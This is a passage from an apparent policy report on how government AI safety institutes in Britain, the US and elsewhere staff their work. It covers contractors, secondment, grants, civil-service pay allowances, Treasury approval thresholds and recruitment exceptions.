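An institute should use its own staff for work that comes up with almost every model or involves secrets that outsiders can't see. Elicitation, reading transcripts and interpreting results meet both conditions. Interpreting results also calls for permanent staff because a minister may ask about a result months after a contractor has left. The institute should fill these three jobs first when it hires permanent staff.

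The workload for other skills is less steady. A biologist may be essential for three months while the institute writes a new set of questions, then have little to do until the next set. A small institute could employ one biologist permanently and bring in contractors for the busy months. The permanent biologist would know the tests and could judge the contractors' work, which nobody else at the institute could do.

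IFP would put few staff on general capability tests because companies already do them well, but it still wants the centre to run and check some of them as an independent evaluator. It thinks the centre could usefully employ far more people than IFP budgeted for to work on detecting hidden back doors and on resistance to attack. It kept those numbers low because outside researchers can do much of that work.

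### Borrowing people

A secondee works at the institute for a fixed period while keeping a job elsewhere. Secondment is useful when the institute needs someone for a year or two, or when the person would not give up a professorship for a civil-service post. DSIT brings in outside specialists through its Expert Exchange Programme, and in 2025/26 it added a separate team to find AI talent for government.

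American agencies can borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, mainly from universities, state and local governments and certain non-profits. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it to four. Another federal agency can also lend an employee while still paying the salary, which is called a non-reimbursable detail. IFP considers both to be stopgaps that would not be enough even for the $26 million version of the centre. That seems right, because the lender can ask for the person back, and few agencies have AI specialists to spare.

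Borrowing works better for skills that other parts of government already have. IFP expects the centre to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with agencies such as the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security. Staff there may already have security clearances and access to suitable laboratories, which would take a new institute a long time to get. AISI can get similar help from the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

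A university fellow can split the week between the institute and a department, which suits general research on methods. Part-time fellows are harder to fit into a pre-release test that may last only a few days, so the institute shouldn't count them as part of its testing team.

People from AI companies know the most about how developers train and test models, and they also have the clearest conflict of interest. A secondee who will return to a developer shouldn't test its products or see its competitors' unreleased models. In a small institute, those limits could rule out most of the useful work a secondee might do.

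The centre can also earn money by evaluating systems for other American agencies, which can pay it under the Economy Act. The payment might cover two more engineers, but the agency that pays will choose the question. If much of the budget came from such work, the centre would have less time for risks that no agency had thought to ask about.

### Buying work from companies

A contract is the best way to get something the institute can describe in advance and check on delivery, such as the cyber ranges that SpecterOps helped AISI design. The institute could also pay a laboratory to try out a protocol or a survey company to recruit participants.

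The main danger of buying in work is that the knowledge leaves with the contractor. AISI's staff knew the "Zero Energy" range well enough to find its faulty router setting and plan a better version. An institute that had bought the range as a product it couldn't inspect might have published the models' success without noticing the fault.

A founder can reduce this risk with a contract that gives the institute the source code, design notes and known solutions, along with the right to change and reuse all of it. At least one of the institute's own engineers should work with the contractor throughout. This takes the engineer away from other work, but it means the institute can repair the range when the contractor is busy or has raised its prices.

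Conflicts of interest are common because the firms that know how to test AI usually work for AI companies too. Irregular, AISI's partner in a study of cyber tests, also evaluates models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Scale AI, which developed the DualChem benchmark with the American centre, sells data to developers, and in 2025 Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of it. There is no sign that this affected DualChem. Still, a contractor that hopes to work for a developer has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, and those that sell security services have a reason to exaggerate the threat. The institute should ask contractors to list their clients and owners, and should have its own staff choose the tests and make the final judgement.

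Support in kind creates a similar problem. HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, up to £200 million in credits to use their models. That is up to twice the lab's £100 million in public money, although credits cost a company less than their list price. AISI already depends on both companies for access to unreleased models. If it also relied on them for credits on that scale, they could damage its research by withdrawing the credits, even without making an explicit threat.

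Like government hiring, buying in work involves delays. A department normally has to advertise a large contract and compare bids, which can take months. The contractor's staff then need security clearance for sensitive work, and if the firm moves a cleared expert to another client, the institute has to wait for a replacement. A cybersecurity project can be divided so that uncleared contractors build the simulated network and only the institute's own staff put unreleased models into it. A chemical or biological project is harder to divide, because the instructions that the outside expert has to judge may be the dangerous part.

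If the European Union's AI Office brings in outside experts for a test, it will need them to stay available until any legal dispute over their findings has ended.

### Grants and cooperative agreements

With a grant, the institute chooses a problem and a researcher, and the researcher largely decides how to study it. This suits questions whose answers nobody can specify in advance, such as how to detect a model that hides its abilities. A grant is a poor way to get a test that the institute needs by a fixed date, because the project may take years and the published findings may be interesting without helping the testers.

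Grants also let an institute benefit from scientists it could never hire. A professor who would refuse a civil-service salary may accept money for two doctoral students, who may later apply for jobs at the institute. But someone has to choose between the proposals and follow the projects. If nobody on the staff has time to read the resulting papers, the institute has supported science but gained little capacity of its own.

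In a cooperative research and development agreement, an American federal laboratory and an outside partner share work on a project. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it can't pay the partner, so the partner has to want the result for its own reasons. The American centre has such an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for analysing data without seeing it. This could help with testing when the institute wants to keep its questions secret from the developer and the developer doesn't want to hand over its model. Software that ran the questions on the model and released only the scores would protect both, though evaluators would still need transcripts to find out whether the model had cheated.

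IFP also supports a bill, the EPIC Act, that would create a NIST Foundation. This non-profit could take money from companies and charities and spend it on fellowships and joint projects more flexibly than NIST can. It would need strict rules on gifts from AI developers, because a developer might fund the post of a fellow who then tests its model.

### Sharing work between small institutes

Australia's A$7.5 million a year would pay for about 21 people if each cost A$250,000 and staff took 70% of the budget. An institute of that size couldn't copy AISI by maintaining cyber ranges, a chemistry and biology programme, a red team and studies of persuasion all at once. If it tried, it would mostly repeat tests that AISI had already done better.

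Specialisation is a better use of the money. One institute could build tests in languages that American and British evaluators don't speak, and another could study the software that controls a particular industry. Members of the international network have already tried this on a small scale. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Singapore's institute led the tests of fraud and data leaks, which other members helped run in several languages, and AISI led the cyber tests. A small institute that contributes one excellent test suite also has something to offer when it asks for the others' results.

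Staff exchanges, which the agreement between Britain and Australia allows, can pass on knowledge that isn't in any published paper. An Australian engineer who spent six months helping to build a range in London would return knowing what went wrong as well as what worked. AISI would gain an engineer for six months, but its staff would have to spend time training them. It could lose out if many countries sent beginners and none sent experts.

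AISI may soon have to decide how much of this help it can give. At the end of November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered its capabilities and expertise to other countries, and independent evaluations to AI companies, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI is also preparing new international standards for discussion. All this takes time from the same technical staff who test new models, and the offer came without a separate budget. A country that plans to rely on AISI should ask for a specific number of staff days or tests, because a general promise of help will be least useful in a month when several companies release models.

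Access to models and intelligence limits specialisation more than money does. Developers make their agreements with individual institutes, so AISI can't simply pass an unreleased model to Australia. Intelligence about weapons or hostile hackers may also not be available to every partner. In September 2026 the White House asked for American tests to come before AISI's, which would also have delayed any country relying on AISI's results. Joint work is therefore safest on open models like Kimi K3.

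Ministers in a small country will also ask about risks outside its institute's specialty. The institute needs two or three generalists who can read a British or American evaluation, repeat part of it on an open model, and explain what it means for the country's hospitals or power grid. If the institute employs about 20 people, it would still have enough besides the generalists for one strong specialist team and its support staff.

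## Paying research scientists within civil-service grades

A government department sets one pay range for everyone in a grade, while AI companies bid for particular people, so an institute of 20 people has the same difficulty with pay as an institute of 200. NIST (2026) advertised in May for a specialist in measuring gene editing at $121,785 to $187,093 a year. An AI scientist in the same pay band at NIST's testing centre has the same range but is more likely to have an offer from a company such as Anthropic.

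A wide pay band gives managers only limited freedom to offer higher starting salaries. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute warned in its *Research Scientist, AISI* advert that new entrants should expect to join on the minimum of the pay band, so a manager can't normally start even an excellent candidate at the top of the grade.

### What one AI company offers in London

Anthropic provides the clearest public evidence of company pay in Britain, because it recruits in London and prints salary ranges in its adverts. In January 2026 it offered £250,000 to £270,000 for a post in which papers on machine learning or AI safety were an advantage. Another advert that month, for someone to help train its models, went up to £435,000. In April it offered £260,000 to £370,000 for research on alignment, or making models behave as people intend, which is probably the nearest match to an AISI job. The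 widest range, £260,000 to £630,000, appears in Built In's *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling*, a copy of an Anthropic advert from May.

A scientist on AISI's top advertised salary of £145,000 who took the alignment post at the bottom of its range would earn £115,000 more a year. Income tax and National Insurance take 47% of earnings at that level, so she would keep about £61,000 of the increase.

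Company staff also receive equity, which can be worth more than their salary. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023. Some of that growth came from investors buying new shares, so an early employee's stake grew less than 225-fold, but it probably still earned them far more than their pay did. Someone joining now can't count on a similar gain. Equity also makes it plausible that AISI staff turned down packages worth millions, which we can't confirm from salary adverts alone.

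All these ranges come from one company. Pay at its competitors is harder to establish. When AISI first advertised, in November 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their pay only as "competitive", according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*.

### AISI's salary in two parts

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff the salary of a civil-service grade plus a supplement called the technical talent allowance. The allowance is paid with the salary, and AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* states that staff can spend it as they like. AISI has paid people this way from the start. One of its first job adverts offered a base salary of £54,710 plus an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290.

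The table combines the salaries the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised in September 2026 with the base salaries in one of its adverts from October 2025. The pension column is 28.97% of the 2026 base.

| Level | Total salary, both years | Base, October 2025 | Base, September 2026 | Allowance, September 2026 | Employer pension, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–35,150 | £11,545 |
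| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–47,645 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–53,380 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–60,395 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,613 |

Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so promotion from one to the other raises only the allowance, by £10,000 to £20,000. The shared base suggests that they belong to the same civil-service grade. If so, AISI can promote an outstanding scientist without first finding her a post with more people to manage, which is how officials usually reach a higher grade.

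The Government Digital, Data and Cyber Pay Framework lets British departments pay allowances for scarce technical skills in hard-to-fill jobs that match a standard list of roles. AISI keeps its research posts outside the framework on the grounds that they need in-depth expertise in frontier AI safety. This lets AISI define its own levels, but means that its posts miss out on the framework's exemption from a limit on pay rises that applies to most other allowances.

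### What the allowance does to the pension

AISI calculates its pension contributions on base salary only. At Level 7 it contributes £21,613 a year, or about 15% of the £145,000 total salary. If the whole salary counted, the contribution would be about £42,000.

The scientist's pension also depends on base salary, because the main civil-service scheme is a defined-benefit scheme, which pays a retirement income calculated from salary regardless of investment returns. Each year of work adds 2.32% of pensionable pay to the member's annual pension. A year at Level 7 therefore adds about £1,730 a year in retirement, compared with about £3,360 if the full salary were pensionable. Members who leave within two years usually get no civil-service pension, only a refund of their own contributions or a transfer to another scheme. Simply adding £21,613 to the government salary can therefore be misleading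 when comparing an 18-month stay at AISI with a company job.

The April 2026 research-scientist advert listed an employer pension contribution of £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, which is 28.97% of the whole salary. AISI's careers page and its September advert both apply that percentage to base pay only, which would give £12,311 on the Level 4 base of £42,495. That makes the higher figure probably a mistake, perhaps from a standard calculation that treats the whole salary as base pay. A candidate choosing between two offers could reasonably have relied on the April figure.

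### A higher base and the same total

AISI's base salaries rose between April and September 2026, by £4,130 at Level 3 and by £5,835 at Levels 6 and 7. At every level, the allowance fell by as much as the base salary rose. A Level 7 scientist who joined in October 2025 earned £145,000, made up of a £68,770 base salary and a £76,230 allowance. One who joined a year later earned the same total, with a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 allowance.

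The newer recruit at Level 7 gets £1,690 more in employer pension contributions. But the scientist's starting salary did not rise, even though starting pay for an official in the same grade with no allowance rose by 8.5%. The adverts cover new recruits, and staff already in post may have had rises. If AISI keeps scientists' starting salaries flat, inflation of 3% a year will cut the real value of a £145,000 salary by about 14% within five years.

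The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026) may explain why AISI moved money from the allowance to base pay. Departments set pay for staff below the senior civil service, but in 2026/27 they could increase the existing workforce's pay bill per head by at most 3.5%. Individual rises can be larger or smaller. New and increased allowances count towards the limit, but employer pension contributions and National Insurance don't. Moving £5,835 from the allowance to base pay therefore adds nothing to the restricted pay bill, whereas raising the total to £150,835 would have added the full £5,835.

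### Why the top salary is £145,000

AISI's top salary is well below the level at which the Treasury's control on senior pay applies. HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) requires a department to get permission from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending, to pay a new appointee more than £174,000. This threshold covers allowances but not an ordinary civil-service pension. AISI could raise Level 7 by £29,000, or 20%, before it needed the Chief Secretary's approval for an appointment.

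The £145,000 figure may be left over from an older rule. It was just below the £150,000 threshold for ministerial approval of new salaries, which the Treasury set in 2017 (Civil Service World, *Departments get greater freedom to raise senior salaries without ministerial approval*) and raised in July 2025 (Markson, 2025, *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval*). AISI was not obliged to change its own pay scale when the threshold rose.

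The 3.5% limit is harder to avoid. Unless the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has agreed separate terms for AISI, a larger rise for AI scientists leaves less for everyone else in the department. Officials can approve a slightly higher rise for a specialist group of fewer than 500 people, as long as it costs less than one percentage point above the limit. Even a 4.5% rise would add only £6,525 to a £145,000 salary.

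Any larger pay increase requires a formal business case. The department has to prove, with figures on vacancies and turnover, that low pay is causing exceptional problems that put its work at severe risk. It also has to recover the cost through savings in the medium term. A tax office might do that by processing returns with fewer people. AISI could perhaps save money by replacing some contractors with permanent staff, but it mostly produces information about risk, and it would struggle to show a saving from that.

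Pay rules seem to restrict AISI's salaries more than its budget does. If 100 technical staff earn £105,000 on average, doubling their pay through the allowance would cost £10.5 million, plus about £1.6 million in National Insurance. Together, that is about a fifth of AISI's basic annual budget of £60 million. Level 7 pay would rise to £290,000, which is within Anthropic's range for the alignment post, though without the equity. Ministers are unlikely to approve this, and the money would have to come from computing, contracts or grants.

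### NIST's pay bands

In NIST's broad pay bands, raises depend on performance and not on length of service. Research scientists at its AI testing centre usually belong to band IV or band V of the scientific and engineering path, called ZP. The 2026 chart, NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026), gives these ranges for the Washington area:

| Band | Equivalent grades on the main scale | Salary from January 2026 |
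|---|---|---|
| ZP-IV | 13 and 14 | $121,785–187,093 |
| ZP-V | 15 | $169,279–197,200 |

The $197,200 is a legal ceiling on salary, so a strong performance rating can't take anyone past it. The ceiling moves slowly, and NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a December 2025 notice for an AI research scientist, listed a maximum of $195,200. That maximum applied in both Washington and San Francisco, despite San Francisco's higher costs.

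Broad bands work well in mid-career. A manager at the centre can raise a good scientist's pay by more than $65,000 within band IV without changing her job. Band V leaves much less room for raises. It spans only $28,000, and NIST pays its most senior scientists and many of their managers the same $197,200. A scientist also can't enter band V on research ability alone. When CAISI advertised for technical staff, it required a year of experience that included leading technical teams and projects.

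At the exchange rate used for the budgets above, AISI's £145,000 is about $193,000, so the two institutes have almost the same maximum pay for a researcher. NIST pays it all as ordinary salary, while AISI pays nearly half as an allowance. British departments could not have copied the American system in 2026/27 because the Cabinet Office refused to consider special cases for performance-based or skill-based pay, though it did ask departments for ideas on both.

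### The EU's contract agents

The European Commission employs many of the AI Office's technical specialists as contract agents for fixed terms, normally up to six years. Under EU staff regulations, posts that require a degree belong to function group IV, which has grades 13 to 18, and the Commission sets each recruit's grade by experience. Experts in attacking language models are therefore on the same pay scale as economists, lawyers and translators.

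The pay is better than it looks because EU staff pay a tax to the EU instead of national income tax, and those who move from another country usually get an expatriation allowance of about 16% of salary. But other EU staff, such as translators, get both on the same terms, so neither helps the Office compete for AI researchers in particular. The Commission also can't create an allowance like AISI's on its own, because the grades are part of EU law and changing them requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

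### Raising the ceiling

A government can keep its grades and allow higher pay for a few people. In Britain this is legally simple, because the £174,000 threshold triggers scrutiny but is not a cap. Recruiters at the AI Security Institute have already shown some flexibility on senior pay. When they advertised for a research director in September 2025, they said senior technical staff usually earned £105,000 to £145,000 and offered to consider more.

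Approval to pay above the threshold takes time, though, and HM Treasury asks departments to allow at least three weeks. If the Chief Secretary approves extra money for an exceptional candidate, the department cannot mention it in the advert, so the people it might attract won't know about it. If the candidate then negotiates for more than the approved figure, the department has to apply again. Once a post has approval, the department can pay the next holder up to 5% more than the last without a new application. Officials paid above the threshold also lose some privacy, because the Cabinet Office (2026) publishes a list of senior officials who earn more than £174,000.

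The United States has senior scientific posts with a higher pay ceiling. According to the Federal Register (2026), their salaries can reach $209,600, or $228,000 in an agency with a certified system for judging performance. Such an agency can pay up to $292,300 a year, including bonuses and other payments. A scientist at NIST's ordinary ceiling could gain at most $30,800 in salary, or 16%, by moving into one of these posts. That raise might persuade someone to stay, but it wouldn't attract many people from companies.

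NIST has more flexibility over pay for temporary work. Its standard rate for an outside expert at the grade 15 level is $484 to $630 a day, but *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026) allows managers to justify a higher rate to match the person's private-sector earnings. This can help NIST bring in someone for three weeks to review the design of a test, but it doesn't help fill a permanent post.

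A modest increase for the most senior scientists looks like good value. Paying ten of them £174,000 instead of £145,000 would cost AISI about £330,000 a year with National Insurance, or about 0.5% of £60 million. Their pay would still be £86,000 below Anthropic's offer, but people who already accept less money for the work may be able to accept that gap and not one of £115,000. Nobody has published evidence on how large a gap they would accept.

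### A separate body with its own pay scale

Founders who want to avoid civil-service grades can set up an arm's-length body, which a minister funds and oversees but does not run from day to day. Such a body can write its own pay scale. In Britain its freedom over pay would still be limited, because the £174,000 threshold and the Cabinet Office's limit on pay rises both cover arm's-length bodies in central government.

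A separate pay scale can also be lower. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, does not use civil-service grades. In October 2026 it offered £96,000 to £115,000 for a leading researcher on language models (The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*), which is less than AISI pays at Level 6. In June it had advertised a two-year research post at £45,505 to £51,465 for someone eligible for the highest common level of security clearance, while AISI's lowest technical level starts at £65,000.

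The Treasury can give a public body a delegation to approve its own salaries above £174,000. It won't do so just because the body wants to pay more, and it normally limits the number of posts and the period. It also expects no one appointed this way to earn more than the chief executive. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advert of June 2026 offered £100,000 to £162,500, so the director could already earn less than a Level 7 scientist. If AISI became a separate body and wanted to pay a scientist £250,000 under a delegation, it would first have to pay its chief executive at least that much.

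In Britain, higher pay is a weak reason to separate an institute from its ministry, though there may be other good reasons. The new body would spend a year or more setting up its own payroll, offices and contracts, and would then have to negotiate pay with the same Treasury.

### Secondment on company pay

A company can lend a scientist to the institute and keep paying her. This is the only one of these options that gives a researcher her full company salary. Under the Treasury's senior pay controls, a department needs no approval if the private employer pays the whole cost. If the department repays part of the salary, only that part counts towards the approval threshold. In HM Treasury's example, a public body borrows someone who earns £250,000 and repays her employer £100,000, which doesn't require the Chief Secretary's approval.

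The objection is that the scientist's income would come from a company whose products the institute examines. Even if the institute keeps her away from developers' models, she might unintentionally choose research questions that suit the company or describe its methods as standard practice. Repaying 40% of her salary, as in the Treasury's example, changes little because the company still pays the rest and decides on her next promotion.

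Ordinary recruits have conflicts of interest as well as secondees. Many hope to work for an AI company later, and some arrive owning shares in one, so technical staff at the American centre have to declare their financial interests when they join and every year afterwards. A secondee's conflict is harder to remove, because an ordinary recruit can sell her shares but a secondee depends on her employer until the secondment ends. American law is stricter on this point and generally forbids companies to top up a federal employee's salary for government work.

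Company-paid secondment is safest for work that doesn't involve unreleased models or judgements about particular developers, such as improving open-source evaluation software. A secondee from a company that builds no frontier models, such as a bank or a security company, could take on a wider range of work. An institute shouldn't rely on company secondees for its core testing team, however generous the offer.

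### Objections from fairness and from the Treasury

With an allowance, a Level 7 scientist earns 94% more than her base salary. An official in the same grade without one may run a larger team, have worked in government for 20 years and be just as good at his job. The difference is more visible at lower levels, where a Level 3 researcher can start on £65,000 while a colleague with the same base salary but no allowance gets £39,850. This is also a policy concern, because the Treasury asks departments to keep senior pay consistent across grades and to consider the effect on the rest of the public sector.

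The usual defense of the allowance is that it reflects a shortage of AI researchers and doesn't imply that they are worth more than other officials. Cutting it would leave the government with fewer people who can test AI models and wouldn't raise anyone else's salary by much. Because the allowance is separate from base salary, the department can reduce it if AI researchers become easier to hire, without changing the pay grade that other officials rely on.

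This reply is weaker when the scarce specialist already works for the government. If AISI uses a large allowance to attract a cyber specialist from another department, the public pays more for someone it already employed, and the other department has a vacancy. The Cabinet Office asks departments to use their pay awards to reduce this competition. Equality law is another reason to be careful with allowances. If most people who receive the allowance are men, and women in the same grade do work of equal value without it, the department may have to prove that the labour market requires the difference.

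The Treasury also has to consider that the heads of other specialist teams can use any exception for AI scientists to argue for one of their own. Britain's new biosecurity laboratory and its unit for rogue AI agents will want some of the same people, so loosening the rules for AISI alone could lead public bodies to bid against each other. The Treasury could partly address this concern by limiting the exception to, say, ten posts for three years, with published salaries and a review at the end, much as it already does with delegations.

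The Treasury could reasonably ask for evidence before approving higher pay. AISI had over 100 technical staff by July 2026, so its salaries are high enough to recruit people who want to do public-interest research. But that doesn't show whether it is getting the people it most needs, because there is no record of the scientists who saw the £145,000 salary and didn't apply. An institute that expects to ask for more money should track, from its first recruitment round, how many candidates refused an offer, what they would have earned elsewhere, and which posts stayed empty as a result.

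## Recruiting and vetting under civil-service rules

A researcher who accepts a government salary can't start until the institute has chosen her lawfully and checked her background. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates appointments to the British civil service, reports in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) that AI specialists normally go from application to joining in one week. That seems too short for anyone who has to give a month's notice, but a candidate with a good offer elsewhere may not wait for a government panel to meet.

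### Advertisement and application

Two 2026 adverts from the AI Security Institute (AISI) show how much the legal route affects who can apply. In April, AISI advertised for a research scientist through fair and open competition. It published all its selection criteria, as the Commission's rules require, and planned to sift CVs and personal statements against the essential criteria. It had not yet set dates for the sift or the interviews, so candidates could not have told another employer when they would hear back from AISI.

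Fixed criteria protect applicants from a panel that changes its requirements, but also stop the panel from crediting a rare skill that nobody thought to put in the advert. The Civil Service Commission (2025) audited departments in 2024–25 and found that common serious breaches included failing to assess candidates on the advertised criteria.

AISI gave itself more freedom in its September advert for the misuse red team by asking applicants to treat the listed skills as examples. This advert also omits the April advert's statement that AISI recruits on merit through fair and open competition. AISI probably meant to fill at least some of these posts through a legal exception, although the advert doesn't name one.

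The April post, though advertised through open competition, had stricter nationality rules than the red-team posts. AISI could not sponsor visas for it and accepted only the usual civil-service nationalities, mainly British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and Europeans with settled status. The red-team posts were potentially open to any nationality, so an American in California could apply for those but normally not for the April post.

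Open competition can also save time later. AISI planned to keep successful candidates from the April campaign on a reserve list for 12 months and could offer them similar posts during that time. A founder who expects to need several research scientists in a year could run one large competition early and appoint from the list.

### Tests and interviews

Technical applicants to the AI Security Institute send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments, and have two to four interviews. Red-team candidates can face six stages: an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders. They also meet some non-technical staff.

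Six hiring stages would take nearly four weeks if each took three working days to arrange and complete. AISI would spend most of that time because it wants to choose well, so an exception from open competition would not cut hiring to a week. Holding several interviews on the same day would save more time.

Interviews also take time from the people who test models. If ten candidates each have four one-hour interviews with two staff members in each, the institute spends 80 staff hours, or about two weeks of one researcher's time. A take-home coding test takes less staff time, but it is now weaker evidence of a candidate's own ability because a coding agent could probably do much of it. AISI lets candidates use AI in their applications as long as their examples are true and come from their own experience.

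Many civil-service interviewers expect candidates to describe a situation, the task, their action and the result, in that order. This format favours people who have practised it, mostly existing officials. AISI doesn't require it even for non-technical posts, although its interviews still follow civil-service rules.

### When a department can skip open competition

The legal duty comes from section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 and applies only to the selection of people who are not already civil servants. Section 12 allows exceptions on two grounds, according to the Act's official notes (2010). The first is that the needs of the civil service justify an exception. The second covers government employment initiatives, such as schemes for people with criminal convictions, and is not relevant to AI researchers.

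The Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* sets out the ten exceptions, which include temporary appointments, secondments and people with highly specialist skills. A department can approve most of them itself for up to two years. It needs the Commission's approval in advance for a longer term, for a second exception for the same person within 12 months, or for a post at or above pay band 2 of the Senior Civil Service, the usual band for directors.

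A post also counts as pay band 2 if its salary reaches the band's minimum, whatever the grade. That minimum was around £100,000 in 2025, and AISI's Level 5 starts at £105,000 because of the technical talent allowance. Appointing a research engineer who manages nobody can therefore require the same approval as appointing a director by exception. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024), the salary rule also applies to secondees, even when their employer pays them. A company-paid secondment may therefore need the Commission's approval even if it doesn't need the Treasury's.

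To get an individual exception, a department finds the person it wants, writes a business case and waits for a decision. The Commission expects it to explain why it can't hold a competition, how it found this person, why the appointment has to last as long as proposed, and how it will fill the post afterwards. In 2024–25 the Commission considered 461 cases, approved 421 as submitted and 32 in part, and refused eight. Refusal is therefore unlikely, but a department may lose a candidate while it prepares the case and waits for the answer.

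### Class Approvals

In 2024 AISI asked the Commission for a faster way to recruit. DSIT argued in its business case that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the technical skills it needed did not exist elsewhere in government. The Commission responded by piloting Class Approvals with AISI.

With a Class Approval, the Commission approves a set number of appointments of a defined type before the department knows whom it will appoint. AISI can then interview a candidate and make an offer without sending the Commission a separate case. The institute still has to wait for permission, but it waits before it has found a candidate, so it doesn't risk losing one during the delay.

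A bulk approval, by contrast, covers a group of people the department has already named, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025). The Commission has used the term more loosely before. Civil Service World's *Civil service watchdog reports 600% increase in 'exceptional' appointments* describes a bulk agreement with Public Health England during the pandemic that began with 40 medically qualified staff and grew to cover up to 1,500. That agreement looks much like a Class Approval, so advance permission for a whole group was less new than the Commission's account of the AISI pilot suggests.

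AISI must keep to agreed types of role and put candidates through agreed steps, including technical and behavioural interviews. DSIT must regularly report the details of each appointee to the Commission. The Commission first allowed a small number of appointments, then raised DSIT's allowance after AISI strengthened its process and improved its reporting. The published account doesn't give the size of the allowance.

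The Commission issued ten Class Approvals in 2024–25, including one that lets the Ministry of Defence bring in Australians for up to five years to learn about nuclear-powered submarines. Another allowed the Central Digital and Data Office to borrow digital specialists from outside organisations. In January 2026 the Commission described the AISI pilot as successful and said it had extended the approach to other organisations. Its account quotes only its own chief executive and AISI's Jade Leung, and gives no figures on how fast AISI now hires or how well the recruits have done.

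### How many exceptions AISI has used

The Commission's list for April to September 2025 names 33 people whom departments appointed at or above pay band 2 under class or bulk approvals. AISI appointed 15 of them.

| Body | Appointments | Type | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 15 | Temporary appointment | 24 months |
| Competition and Markets Authority | 12 | Secondment | 5–8 months |
| Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office | 4 | Secondment | 24 months |
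| Department for Education | 1 | Secondment | 24 months |
| DSIT's digital programme | 1 | Secondment | 6 months |

The 15 include the heads of testing and alignment, several software and research engineers, a data scientist and the chief information security officer. Six have notification dates in late October, after the period in the title, so the list may cover nearly seven months. Fifteen people is a large part of recruitment for an institute that had just over 100 technical staff in July 2026.

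The true number of exceptions is probably higher, because the list leaves out people whose names are confidential and anyone below the pay band 2 threshold, which would include most Level 3 and Level 4 researchers. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom-of-information request reports 13 appointments by exception in July 2024 and three in August. The department said that many of its recent exceptions were for AISI's technical staff, but gave no separate figure. Across the whole civil service, about 7% of new appointments in 2024–25 were exceptions (4,498 out of 60,544).

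AISI is also the only body on the list that used temporary appointments. Unlike a lawyer on secondment to the Competition and Markets Authority, a temporary researcher at AISI may have no employer to return to. The exception that allows these appointments fits AISI's work rather awkwardly, because the Commission says it is for urgent or short-term roles and doesn't require unusual skills. AISI needs researchers with unusual skills, and its need isn't short-term, since DSIT has planned its budget up to 2029/30.

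The 24-month terms raise a similar doubt. In its 2024 review, the Civil Service Commission criticised departments that took the full two years without explaining why they couldn't hold a competition sooner. All 15 AISI appointments have the same length, which suggests a standard contract rather than a separate judgement about each post, though AISI may have given a good explanation in its business case.

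The appointments that AISI reported in April 2025 will end around April 2027. AISI can ask the Commission to extend them, or the researchers can compete for permanent posts. AISI can also make a temporary appointment permanent under another exception, if the Commission approves a fair, merit-based way of assessing the person. A founder who uses exceptions should plan for this second decision when making the first appointment, because a researcher unsure whether her job will continue may start looking for another months before it ends.

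### Direct hire at NIST

The American centre, CAISI, avoids ordinary competition through direct-hire authority, which lets an agency appoint any qualified applicant in an occupation with a severe shortage of candidates. Federal agencies normally rate and rank applicants and give preference to military veterans. When CAISI advertised for technical staff on its Frontier Assessment team in 2026, it planned to skip both steps and give the selecting official the names of everyone who met the minimum requirements to choose from.

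Scientists can find it hard to meet those requirements. NIST classed the job as an information technology post, perhaps because its direct-hire authority covered that occupation. Applicants needed IT-related experience that showed attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. They also needed a year of specialised experience, such as technical AI research or building software systems. Education didn't count, so a doctorate in machine learning was not enough to qualify.

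Applicants had to fit all the evidence of their qualifications into a two-page résumé, because reviewers would ignore any further pages. An academic's CV can run to ten pages, mostly publications. If she sent it unchanged, reviewers might see her degrees and a list of papers but nothing about customer service, and mark her "not qualified" before an AI expert had read her application. She could ask them to reconsider, but this would take more time.

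A researcher who has helped people use her team's software could reasonably claim the experience that the customer-service rule requires, because NIST counts other agencies and anyone who uses the products of an applicant's work unit as customers. Unpaid work also counts, which helps people who learned by contributing to open-source projects. Applicants from outside government may not know this, so NIST could publish a sample résumé for an AI researcher at almost no cost.

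Some obligations remain even with direct hire. NIST must give priority to certain federal employees who have lost their jobs if it rates them as well qualified. It may also require a new recruit to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job ends without written certification that keeping her advances the public interest. If the recruit stays, NIST can extend the appointment up to four years without another competition, twice as long as the terms on AISI's list.

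Direct-hire authority is useful only when the centre has vacancies, and it had none at the end of September 2026. The Applied Systems team also takes part in a research associateship programme run through the National Academies. NIST lists application rounds in February and August, so someone who just misses one must wait about six months for the next.

### Nationality and clearance

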